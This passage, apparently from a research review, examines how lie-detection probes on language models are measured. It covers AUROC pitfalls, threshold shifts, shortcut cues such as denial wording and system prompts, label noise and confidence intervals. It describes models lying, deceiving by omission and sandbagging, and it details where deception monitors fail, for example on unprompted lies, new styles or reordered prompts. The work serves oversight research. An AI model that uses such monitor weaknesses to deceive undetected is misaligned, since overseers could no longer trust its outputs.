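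The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench contains lies about hazardous knowledge, in which a model claims not to know an answer that it has been shown to know. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC on this dataset was 0.936, but at the benchmark's threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.500, so it flagged practically none of the honest answers either. Nearly the whole dataset scored below the top 1% of ordinary responses. The lies still scored higher than most of the honest answers around them, which is all that AUROC measures. (Part of that ranking may reflect the wording of the replies.)

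They also set thresholds on the honest answers in each dataset. Their comparison includes two directions built without any labelled lies. The persona direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction compares questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. These are averages over five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama:

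| Detector | Recall at the control threshold | In-setting honest responses flagged at that threshold | Recall when 1% of in-setting honest responses are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Persona direction | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Sum of the two directions | 47% | 7% | 38% |

Which detector looks best depends on how the threshold is set. At the control threshold, the sum of the two directions catches the most lies, but it also flags 7% of the honest answers, compared with 3% for the persona direction. When both are limited to flagging 1% of the honest answers, the persona direction catches more lies than the sum.

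Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors this way on four models, and none caught half of the lies on any model. The best result was 47%, by the persona direction on Llama. On the other three models, the best detector caught 43%, 23% and 3%.

The source of the threshold explains the complete failure on hazardous knowledge, but changing it doesn't raise recall much on average. For the instruction-pair probe, average balanced accuracy rises only from 0.626 to 0.652. A better-placed threshold with the same false-positive rate would therefore still miss most of the missed lies, because too many honest answers score higher than they do.

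A threshold set on curated examples can also flag too many harmless texts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of probes for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. Prompts from real users scored higher, so the threshold flagged more than 5% of them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts by similarity. Its threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies for each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 new harmless replies for the first model and 69 of 192 for the second. Neither study is about deception, but a deception probe's threshold could fail in the same way.

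### Balanced accuracy when scores shift

Liars' Bench and Cooney and colleagues both report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and (1 − false-positive rate), at a threshold set on control responses. This makes it sensitive to any shift in scores between the control responses and the test set. Suppose that honest control scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that deceptive scores have the same spread and a mean of 3. The threshold that flags 1% of the control responses is 2.33. Now suppose every score in a new dataset, honest and deceptive, is higher or lower by 3:

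| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% | 1% | 87% |
| Up by 3 | 0.98 | 100% | 75% | 62% |
| Down by 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 0% | 50.5% |

The downward shift resembles the result on hazardous knowledge. *REDE* (2026), a study of cancer diagnosis from gene activity, reports a clear case of the opposite shift. Two models for breast cancer had AUROCs of 0.989 and 0.994 on new patients, but at the thresholds chosen on earlier data, they classified every sample as a tumour, which gave them a balanced accuracy of 0.500.

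When the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest responses in the setting being tested, a shift in all the scores doesn't affect recall, because the threshold moves with them. Recall then measures how many deceptive responses score above all but the top 1% of honest ones. Recall at a threshold carried over from another setting also depends on whether that threshold still fits. Operators have to choose a monitor's threshold in advance, so the carried-over figure is closer to what they would see.

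But balanced accuracy can be near 50% even if scores haven't shifted. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it equals 49.5% plus half the recall, so any probe with low recall scores close to chance. Cooney and colleagues tested an instruction-pair probe on models they had trained to deny a hidden belief or behaviour. The median balanced accuracy was 52%, down from 85% on lies the models had been prompted to tell, while AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean a recall of 9% at a 1% false-positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 54%, without any shift. With the best threshold, balanced accuracy would be 68%. The near-chance result may therefore come mostly from applying a strict threshold to a probe that is mediocre at ranking lies above honest answers.

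A shift in a dataset's scores leaves AUROC unchanged only if researchers compute AUROC separately for each dataset. If they pool datasets whose scores lie at different levels, honest responses from a high-scoring dataset can outscore lies from a low-scoring one, which lowers AUROC. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes a similar point about matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, where a probe can order most pairs correctly even though no single threshold is useful. Suppose a probe gives the lie and the honest answer to one question scores of 1 and 0, those to a second question 3 and 2, and those to a third 5 and 4. The lie scores higher in every matched pair, but comparing every lie with every honest answer gives an AUROC of only 6/9. The second comparison is the relevant one for a monitor that applies one threshold to all questions.

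### Objections to fixing the rate

The false-positive rate is an arbitrary choice, and published choices vary widely. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports recall at 1% on the MASK honesty benchmark and argues that this measure can matter more than AUROC when stakes are high and monitoring is costly. *Beyond AUROC* uses 5%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which moves monitoring probes from one language model to another, uses 10%. The strictest rate that Carlini and colleagues suggest is 0.001%.

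*Relative Representations* found larger gaps between probes in recall than in AUROC, even at a 10% false-positive rate, although both measures ranked the probes in the same order. On one dataset, a probe built for the model it monitored had a recall of 82.0%, compared with 55.4% for a probe transferred from other models.

Which probe catches more lies can also depend on the false-positive rate. On Llama, when 1% of honest answers from the same setting were flagged, Al Zami and colleagues' instruction-pair probe caught 32% of lies, and a persona direction built from an earlier study's characters caught 34%. At 10%, the instruction-pair probe was ahead, with 66% against 58%. The gap at 1% is small enough that it could be due to chance, but whenever two probes' ROC curves cross, a researcher who picks the rate after seeing the curves can choose which probe comes out ahead.

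Natarajan and colleagues say that the balance between recall and precision should depend on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. This is sensible for a particular deployment, but a research paper usually isn't written for one organisation. Reporting recall at several false-positive rates, as the forum post proposes, mostly solves this problem. Partial AUROC helps less, because its value depends on the upper limit set for the false-positive rate and it combines thresholds that would be better kept separate for different monitors.

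A badly placed threshold can also make a probe that ranks responses well look useless. Someone who saw only that a probe flagged none of 139 lies would probably discard it, even though a new threshold might have been enough to make it useful. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), probes judged whether a video model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. When the share of positives differed from that in the training data, the old threshold was about 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Resetting it with eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of that loss. On balanced datasets, where the old threshold was already nearly optimal, the same procedure reduced accuracy.

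Eight examples are too few to locate the top 1% of honest scores. That takes at least a hundred honest responses, and preferably many more. When deception is rare, unlabelled traffic can supply them. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a threshold that flags 1% of all responses must flag between 0.9% and 1% of the honest ones. But that rate is an average over every kind of task the monitor covers. If honest answers under pressure score higher than ordinary conversation, they will make up most of the false alarms, and their false-positive rate could be far above 1%.

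## How the choice of test examples changes the score

AUROC and AUPRC depend on both the probe and the test examples. The same probe can get a very different score when the lies are worded differently, when nobody has told the model to lie, or when the honest responses are easier to recognise. A formula can correct for a change in prevalence, but not for these changes in the kind of examples used.

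### When the wording gives the lie away

In the Liars' Bench dataset on hazardous knowledge, the model must say only whether it knows the answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. Llama-3.3-70B denies knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies but in only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers.

Al Zami and colleagues scored a detector that ignores the activations and only checks whether the reply denies knowing the answer. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of its recall and (1 − false-positive rate), because tied pairs count as half. For this detector, that is (125/139 + 1,865/2,000)/2, or 0.916. Its average precision is about 0.44, nearly seven times the prevalence of 6.5%.

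The benchmark's own probe, at layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on the same responses. A probe that scored every denial below every claim of knowledge would get 0.08, so the benchmark's probe may be giving denials low scores whether they are true or false. At layer 40, a probe trained in the same way gets 0.936, which is only 0.02 better than checking for a denial.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that consist of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." This leaves 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The wording detector now ties every pair and scores 0.5, so a probe can do better only by using something other than the words of the reply. (The activations still reflect the question.) As a second check, they scored 1,000 random directions. The last row of this table gives the AUROC that the best 2.5% of those directions exceed:

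| Detector | AUROC on all replies | AUROC on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply deny knowledge? | 0.916 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-pair probe, layer 40 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Persona direction | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Best 2.5% of random directions | 0.926 | 0.733 |

On the full dataset, one random direction in forty scores above 0.926, so the trained probe's 0.936 is weak evidence that it learned anything about lying. The persona direction does no better than the best random directions in either column. Another version of the persona direction, built only from characters who deny or admit to knowing something, flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and almost none of the honest claims of knowledge, so it detects denial rather than lying. Its balanced accuracy was still 91%.

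The control fixes the wording of the reply but not the question. The model lied about some questions and was honestly ignorant about others, so a probe could still separate the two groups by topic or difficulty. The knowledge direction beats the random directions clearly on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but it does not beat them on a Gemma model, for which only 34 lies were available.

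A wording-only baseline can also rule out wording as the explanation for a probe's high score. Kumar trained a text classifier on the words of responses from four Gemma 3 models, and it scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, while the activation probes scored at least 0.998. The words of the responses therefore can't explain the probes' near-perfect scores, but the system prompts still can, since Kumar's probe gave high scores to correct answers written under a prompt to lie.

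### Instructed and spontaneous lies

In most test sets, the model lies because a prompt tells it to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used DolusChat, a set of scenarios in which the system prompt contains an awkward fact and a user asks about it. In one, a supply-chain assistant has delivered only 60% of the food it promised to a refugee shelter, and the programme's coordinator asks for an update. Two Llama models wrote truthful and deceptive responses. For most of the deceptive responses, an added instruction told the model to deceive, but in some cases it deceived the user without one.

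The comparison uses a paired AUC, the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than the truthful response to the same scenario. Hollinsworth and colleagues paired the responses because models may lie spontaneously only in certain kinds of scenario, and responses to those scenarios might get unusual scores whether or not the model lies.

For instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For unprompted lies, it depended on the model and on the probe's training data:

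| Model | Probe trained on the model's own responses | Probe trained on ready-made responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The study's overall AUROC for the larger model is 0.98, calculated on instructed and unprompted lies together. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses, about 4%, were unprompted. AUROC is an average over the lies, so a probe that ranked every instructed lie above every honest response but scored the unprompted lies at random would also get 0.98.

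Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle. Many work by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments have been safe. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" response disclose, in nearly the same words, that explosives passed through undetected. Their scores are within 0.01 of each other, which is hard to count as a failure of the probe.

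The gap therefore has at least two possible causes, the missing instruction and the milder deception, and this comparison can't separate them. Testing on subtle instructed lies or blatant spontaneous ones would help. Either way, a high score on instructed lies is poor evidence of how well a monitor will work in use, where a model may deceive people subtly and without being told to.

### The same answers under another system prompt

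When the system prompt tells a model to lie, a probe can use that instruction to predict the label before the model has answered. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much probes rely on such cues by having three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A model answered each question twice, truthfully as the default assistant and falsely in character.

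If each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which they placed both answers after the character's prompt. They tested eight earlier probes this way, along with a probe of their own. These are some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the characters:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt |
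|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Probe trained on role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| DolusChat probe | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| The study's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe uses the activations at the model's answer to that follow-up question. Its score falls from 0.901 to 0.328 even though the answers to the original questions are word for word the same. The DolusChat probe's score barely changes, probably because its training data pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same system prompt, so the probe couldn't learn to use the prompt as a clue to the label.

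Moving the truthful answer also makes it out of character and much less likely under the model's own probabilities. Von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests in which the truth conflicts with likelihood, with a character's private belief, or with an instruction. In the third test, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

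Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, including the DolusChat probe at 0.03. They ranked the correct but disobedient answers as more deceptive than the wrong but obedient ones. The study's own probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, as expected, because its training data included correct answers that disobey instructions. Other shortcuts probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was close to perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

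Calling these failures of lie detection is also open to a serious objection. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the character believes it. A model that is fully in character may not be lying in the ordinary sense, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs could then be right not to flag the statement. They defend their definition on safety grounds, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the character believes it. The low scores show that the probes can't be relied on to flag falsehoods in role-play, but whether they also show a failure to detect deception depends on how lying is defined.

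### New datasets and new styles

Kumar trained a separate probe on each of three datasets and tested each probe on all three. The datasets contain instructed false answers, role-played deception and statements from MASK that contradict the model's belief. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | On role-play | On MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
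| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets could have reported a perfect probe. Two of the scores on MASK are far below 0.5, so those probes mostly rank honest answers above lies. Kumar checked whether the choice of layer explained the low scores by retraining probes at the layer that suited the new dataset. On average, this didn't improve the scores at either model size tested.

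A small independent replication on five open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, found the same pattern. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but fell to 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. In five of those tests, probes trained on role-play were applied to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a task. They scored between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest responses above deceptive ones. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The role-play examples were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so format may be part of the cause. The responses also came from Llama-3.3-70B rather than from the small models being probed.

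A probe can fail when the style of the responses changes, even if the topic doesn't. Kumar took probes trained on plain instructed lies and tested them on responses in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each. The mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the difference to the larger model following style instructions more faithfully.

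Kumar then added responses in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data rather than from how models represent deception.

The rise from 0.485 to 0.983 overstates the benefit of the new training data. The second experiment also used a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, and at that layer the probe trained without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. When the layer is kept the same, the extra training data added about 0.06 on both models. Every deceptive response also still came from a system prompt that asked for deception, so a probe that recognises such prompts in any style would get the same scores.

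### Pooled and averaged scores

A paper that tests a probe on several datasets can pool all the responses and calculate one AUROC, or calculate an AUROC for each dataset and average them. Only the pooled AUROC depends on how the probe's scores in one dataset compare with its scores in another.

Suppose a probe gives every lie in one dataset a score of 0.9 and every honest answer 0.6. In a second dataset, it gives every lie 0.5 and every honest answer 0.2. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on each dataset, so the average is also 1.0. Now suppose the datasets are pooled and all four groups are the same size. In a quarter of the pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores 0.5 and the honest answer 0.6, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Average precision falls from 1.0 to 0.83.

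Pooling can also make a useless probe look good. Suppose the first dataset has 90 lies and 10 honest answers, and the second has 10 lies and 90 honest answers. A probe that gives every response in the first dataset 0.8 and every response in the second 0.3 separates only the datasets. Its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, because every pair is tied. After pooling, 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs are correct and 1,800 are tied, so the AUROC is 0.90. Average precision is 0.86, with half the responses deceptive. The role-play answers that kept their own prompts are an extreme case, because all the lies had one kind of prompt and all the honest answers had another.

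A score pooled across tasks suits a monitor with a single threshold only if the mix of test examples resembles what the monitor will receive. Scoring each task separately is better for finding out whether a probe distinguishes lies from honest answers within a task.

Most of a gain in an average of separate scores can come from one dataset. Al Zami and colleagues built a persona direction from an earlier study's characters, then added ten new characters, four of whom deny knowledge that they have. The average AUROC over five datasets rose by 0.101. About two thirds of that gain came from the hazardous-knowledge dataset, where the score rose from 0.593 to 0.912. Simply checking for a denial scores 0.916 on that dataset. Reporting the separate scores next to the average makes it easy to see when one dataset accounts for most of a gain.

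### Easy honest responses

An honest response is an easy negative if the probe scores it below nearly every lie. In the hazardous-knowledge dataset, 1,865 of the 2,000 honest answers claim knowledge, so they are easy negatives for any detector that responds to denials. A probe that ranked those 1,865 below every lie, but did no better than chance at separating the 135 honest denials from lies, would have an AUROC of 0.966.

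Easy negatives affect AUROC and AUPRC differently when researchers add them to a test set. In the ranking D H D H H D H H H H, the last four honest responses are easy. This is what happens if the test set has none of them, four of them or 97 of them:

| Easy honest responses | AUROC | Average precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 30% |
| 97 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 3% |

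Suppose a test set contains three lies, and we add honest responses that the probe ranks below all of them. AUROC rises because each added response creates three correctly ordered pairs. Average precision stays at 0.72 because it depends only on which responses rank above each lie. But the average precision of a random ranking falls roughly in line with the proportion of lies, so the same 0.72 looks increasingly impressive by comparison.

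Replacing hard honest responses with easy ones raises both AUROC and AUPRC, even when the number of honest responses stays the same. Suppose a probe ranks three deceptive (D) and seven honest (H) responses, from highest score to lowest, as D H D H H D H H H H. Replacing the honest response in second place with one that ranks last gives D D H H D H H H H H. AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.90 and average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.72 to 0.87, although the probe hasn't improved. Reporting AUPRC instead of AUROC therefore doesn't correct for a test set whose honest responses are too easy.

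Researchers have good reason to include easy negatives in a test set. Most of what a deployed monitor reads will probably be easy, so leaving those responses out would make the monitor look worse than it is. But when a single score covers both easy and hard negatives, it depends mostly on how many easy ones the researchers happened to include.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a share *a* of the responses labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share *b* of those labelled honest are really deceptive. If the mislabelled responses are otherwise typical of their true class, a probe with a true AUROC of *A* has a measured AUROC of

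0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

Pairs with two correct labels contribute *A*. Pairs with one wrong label contain two responses of the same true class and contribute 0.5, and pairs with two wrong labels contribute 1 − *A*. The formula is the sum of these contributions, weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs.

Wrong labels of this kind pull every score towards 0.5, but as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, they don't change which of two probes scores higher. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) and *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) describe the equivalent result for training, that the ranking with the best AUROC on the noisy labels also has the best AUROC on the clean ones.

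Error rates in real labels can be large. Another Liars' Bench dataset contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics that a model answers correctly when they are asked neutrally but incorrectly when the prompt makes the harm obvious. Cooney and colleagues asked a second model, trained not to refuse, whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct. It disagreed on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.765.

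The true effect is probably smaller, because the checking model also makes mistakes and a wrong answer key doesn't always mean a wrong label. For example, a model that believes the wrong answer and then gives a different one under pressure is still lying. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how the disagreement affects published results.

Test examples from models that developers have trained to lie may not be lies at all. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of the models hold the beliefs they supposedly deny. For example, a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might just produce the denial without holding any belief about the user's gender. In the worst case, every "lie" in such a test set is mislabelled, and a perfect lie detector gets an AUROC of 0.5.

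The formula can also show that a probe is detecting something other than lies. In Kumar's dataset of instructed lies, 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples are mislabelled. A detector that responded only to whether an answer was a lie could therefore score at most about 0.80 to 0.86, but Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998.

When deception is rare, AUPRC is much more sensitive than AUROC to lies mislabelled as honest. For example, a test set might contain 100 labelled lies and 9,900 responses labelled honest, 100 of which are actually lies. A perfect detector would rank all 200 lies above the honest responses, in no particular order. Its AUROC would be 0.995, but its average precision would be only about 0.51, because half of the lies it flags would count as false positives. Treating unlabelled traffic as honest is likely to cause this problem.

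The instructions given to a judge model can change many labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same 200 responses from a Llama model twice, with different instructions. It called 57.5% of them deceptive under the first instructions and 74% under the second, which put more emphasis on omissions and evasions. The labels differed on 33 responses, and a person who didn't know which instructions had produced each label agreed with the second label on 28 of them.

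### Failures that no metric can repair

Calculating the score differently can fix some of these problems. Scoring each dataset separately removes the effects of pooling, and calculating the score against only the difficult honest responses keeps easy ones from raising it.

A probe that relies on a shortcut can get the same AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate as one that detects lying, because all three metrics are calculated only from the scores and the labels. For example, if every lie in a test set is a denial and every honest answer is a claim of knowledge, a probe that detects denials can produce exactly the same ranking as a probe that detects lying. The same is true of a probe that detects prompts asking for a lie, if every lie in the test set follows such a prompt.

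A metric can't measure how well a probe detects a kind of lie that the test set doesn't contain. If the probe's errors match errors in the labels, as in Kumar's mislabelled examples, they raise the score. Fixing these problems takes better labels or new examples, such as honest denials in the same words as the lies, or truthful answers placed after a deceptive character's prompt.

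## How much a score can owe to chance

A test set is a sample, so the same probe would score slightly differently on another set of deceptive and honest responses of the same kinds. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of deceptive responses, because test sets usually contain far fewer of them than honest ones. For example, the AgentDecept probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 295 honest runs and only 37 deceptive ones.

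### The standard error of AUROC

Those runs form 10,915 pairs, which looks like a lot of data, but the pairs aren't independent. A single deceptive run with an unusually low score can lose to dozens of honest runs at once. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error (the typical gap between a measured score and the true one) that accounts for this:

SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*_D − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*_H − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*_D *n*_H) )

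*A* is the AUROC, and *n*_D and *n*_H are the numbers of deceptive and honest responses. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random deceptive responses both outscore one random honest response, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random deceptive response outscores two random honest ones.

Each deceptive response outscores some share of the honest responses. *A* is the average of those shares and *Q*₂ is the average of their squares, so *Q*₂ − *A*² is their variance. Similarly, each honest response is outscored by some share of the deceptive responses, and *Q*₁ − *A*² is the variance of those shares.

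Anyone with the scores can calculate both *Q*s directly. A reader who has only the AUROC can estimate them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which are exact when both groups' scores follow exponential distributions. On Hanley and McNeil's 109 brain scans, either method gives a standard error of about 0.032.

For the AgentDecept probe, *Q*₁ is 0.9589 and *Q*₂ is 0.9686. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.02, 0.02 and 2.99, which give a standard error of about 0.017. The last term accounts for nearly all of the error, and the number of honest runs almost cancels out of it, leaving (*Q*₂ − *A*²)/*n*_D. Doubling the honest runs to 590 would therefore leave the standard error at about 0.017, while doubling the deceptive runs to 74 would lower it to 0.012.

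The standard error depends on the exponential assumption. If the scores were instead normally distributed with equal spread, it would be only about 0.010, though the deceptive runs would still contribute about nine tenths of the variance.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Zhang and colleagues derived their 477 task variants from 257 source tasks, so some runs may share most of their content. If the 37 deceptive runs came in near-identical pairs, the standard error would rise from 0.017 to about 0.024.

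### Intervals near the ceiling

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the AgentDecept probe, which scored 0.979, it runs from 0.946 to 1.012, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. The interval shouldn't be symmetric, because the true value can be much further below 0.979 than above it.

A logit interval fixes this by using ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), which can take any value. The logit of 0.979 is 3.84. Dividing the original standard error by *A*(1 − *A*) gives a standard error of 0.81 on this scale, so the interval runs from 2.25 to 5.43. Converting the ends back gives an AUROC between 0.905 and 0.996. The probe may therefore order between 0.4% and 9.5% of pairs wrongly.

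Bootstrapping is another way to calculate the interval. The researcher draws 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After 1,000 such draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval. The interval can't go above 1, because both ends come from AUROCs of actual rankings, which never exceed 1.

Both methods fail when the measured AUROC is exactly 1. The logit is infinite, and every bootstrap sample also scores 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width however small the test set. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* describes several alternatives adapted from intervals for a simple proportion.

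### Counting lies and false alarms

At its strictest threshold, the AgentDecept probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs, a recall of 19%. An exact 95% interval for that recall runs from 8% to 35%. A probe with a true recall of 8% would catch seven or more of 37 runs about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 35% would catch seven or fewer about as often.

| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
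|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 19% | 8% to 35% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

A 95% confidence interval is "exact" if, when the sampling is repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true value, whatever that value is (Webber, 2012, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*). Without an interval, a recall of 18.9% looks equally precise whether it comes from 37 lies or 3,700. Webber, writing about document searches, points out that reporting an estimate without an interval gives no credit for a larger sample, which weakens the incentive to collect one.

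False-positive rates have the same problem, and it gets worse at the low rates a monitor may need. If a probe's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* honest responses is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so if it flags none, any rate below about 3/*n* is still plausible. With 295 honest runs and no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest responses with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

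Estimating a false alarm rate precisely takes more data than showing that it falls below some limit. Ten false alarms among 10,000 honest responses give an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Too few honest responses also make the threshold unreliable. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1% of 2,000 control responses, so the 20 highest-scoring responses determined it. Its long-run false-positive rate on responses of the same kind would probably be between 0.6% and 1.5%. They also set thresholds on each dataset's own honest answers, and one of their Llama datasets has only 100. Flagging 1% of those means flagging one answer, and a threshold just below that answer's score could have a long-run false-positive rate from 0.03% to 3.6%. The exact interval for recall does not include this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the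 threshold were fixed.

### AUPRC with few deceptive responses

Because AUPRC depends heavily on the top of the ranking, swapping two responses there can change it a lot. In the ranking D H D H H D H H H H, where D is a deceptive response and H an honest one, swapping the first two lowers average precision from 0.72 to 0.56, but AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.76.

In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (2013), Boyd, Eng and Page used simulations to test different ways of computing AUPRC. They drew scores from known distributions, so they could calculate the true AUPRC and compare the estimates with it. When a test set had 10 positives among 100 examples, most methods gave values that were too high on average. Average precision is one of three methods they recommend, because its bias was smaller than that of most methods and disappeared as the test sets grew.

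The simulations also tested 95% intervals for AUPRC at a prevalence of 10%. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, approaching 95% only in large test sets. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation did worse, and in a few cases contained the true value less than 75% of the time. Cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and scores each separately, so with 20 positives, each part has about two. Both methods calculate AUPRC on samples with fewer distinct examples than the full test set, which makes the estimates more biased, so the intervals centre on the wrong value.

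Two simple formulas gave better intervals, which contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The first treats AUPRC as a proportion with a standard error of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*_D), where *P* is the AUPRC and *n*_D is the number of deceptive responses. For an AUPRC of 0.72 with 37 deceptive responses, the standard error is 0.074, and the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.86. The second calculates the interval on the logit scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and gives 0.56 to 0.84. Even with thousands of honest responses, this AUPRC would be uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

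These formulas may understate the effect of chance when deception is much rarer than in the simulations. They don't account for the number of honest responses, but at very low prevalence, AUPRC depends on the few honest responses that outscore the lies. Recalculating AUPRC for a lower reference prevalence causes the same problem.

Fitting a smooth model could reduce the noise, but the evidence is mixed. Boyd and colleagues fitted normal distributions directly to the scores and found that the estimates approached the wrong value when the scores weren't normal. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues got accurate estimates from a more flexible model in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve* (2016). Their model assumes only that some increasing transformation would make both groups' scores normal. Its intervals were at least as accurate as those from the alternatives,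 even when the scores themselves weren't normal.

### Two probes on the same responses

When two probes are tested on the same responses, an interval for the difference between their scores is a better basis for comparison than a separate interval for each. A test set with unusually subtle lies lowers both scores, so much of the uncertainty in each score cancels in the difference. The interval for the difference is found by calculating both probes' scores on every bootstrap sample and recording the difference.

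Al Zami and colleagues compared the knowledge direction with the instruction-pair probe on the 78 lies and 112 honest answers with identical wording. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.793 (interval 0.728 to 0.852), and the instruction-pair probe had 0.779. The paired interval for the difference of 0.014 runs from −0.018 to 0.044. It would be nearly three times as wide if the two scores were equally uncertain but independent.

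Pairing can also reveal a difference between two probes when their separate intervals overlap. On the same responses, the sum of the persona and knowledge directions scored 0.787, and the persona direction alone scored 0.721. Separate intervals of the usual width for this test set would overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.037 to 0.098, so the sum is very probably better at ranking lies of this kind.

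Al Zami and colleagues call two detectors "level" when the paired interval includes zero, but one may still be better than the other. For example, the knowledge direction could be 0.044 better than the instruction-pair probe, or 0.018 worse.

All of these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test responses. Each bootstrap sample uses the same trained probe, so the intervals leave out how much the score would vary with different training data. That variation could be larger than the uncertainty in the intervals, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the training prompt pair explained most of the variance in their probes' performance.

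### Random directions as a baseline

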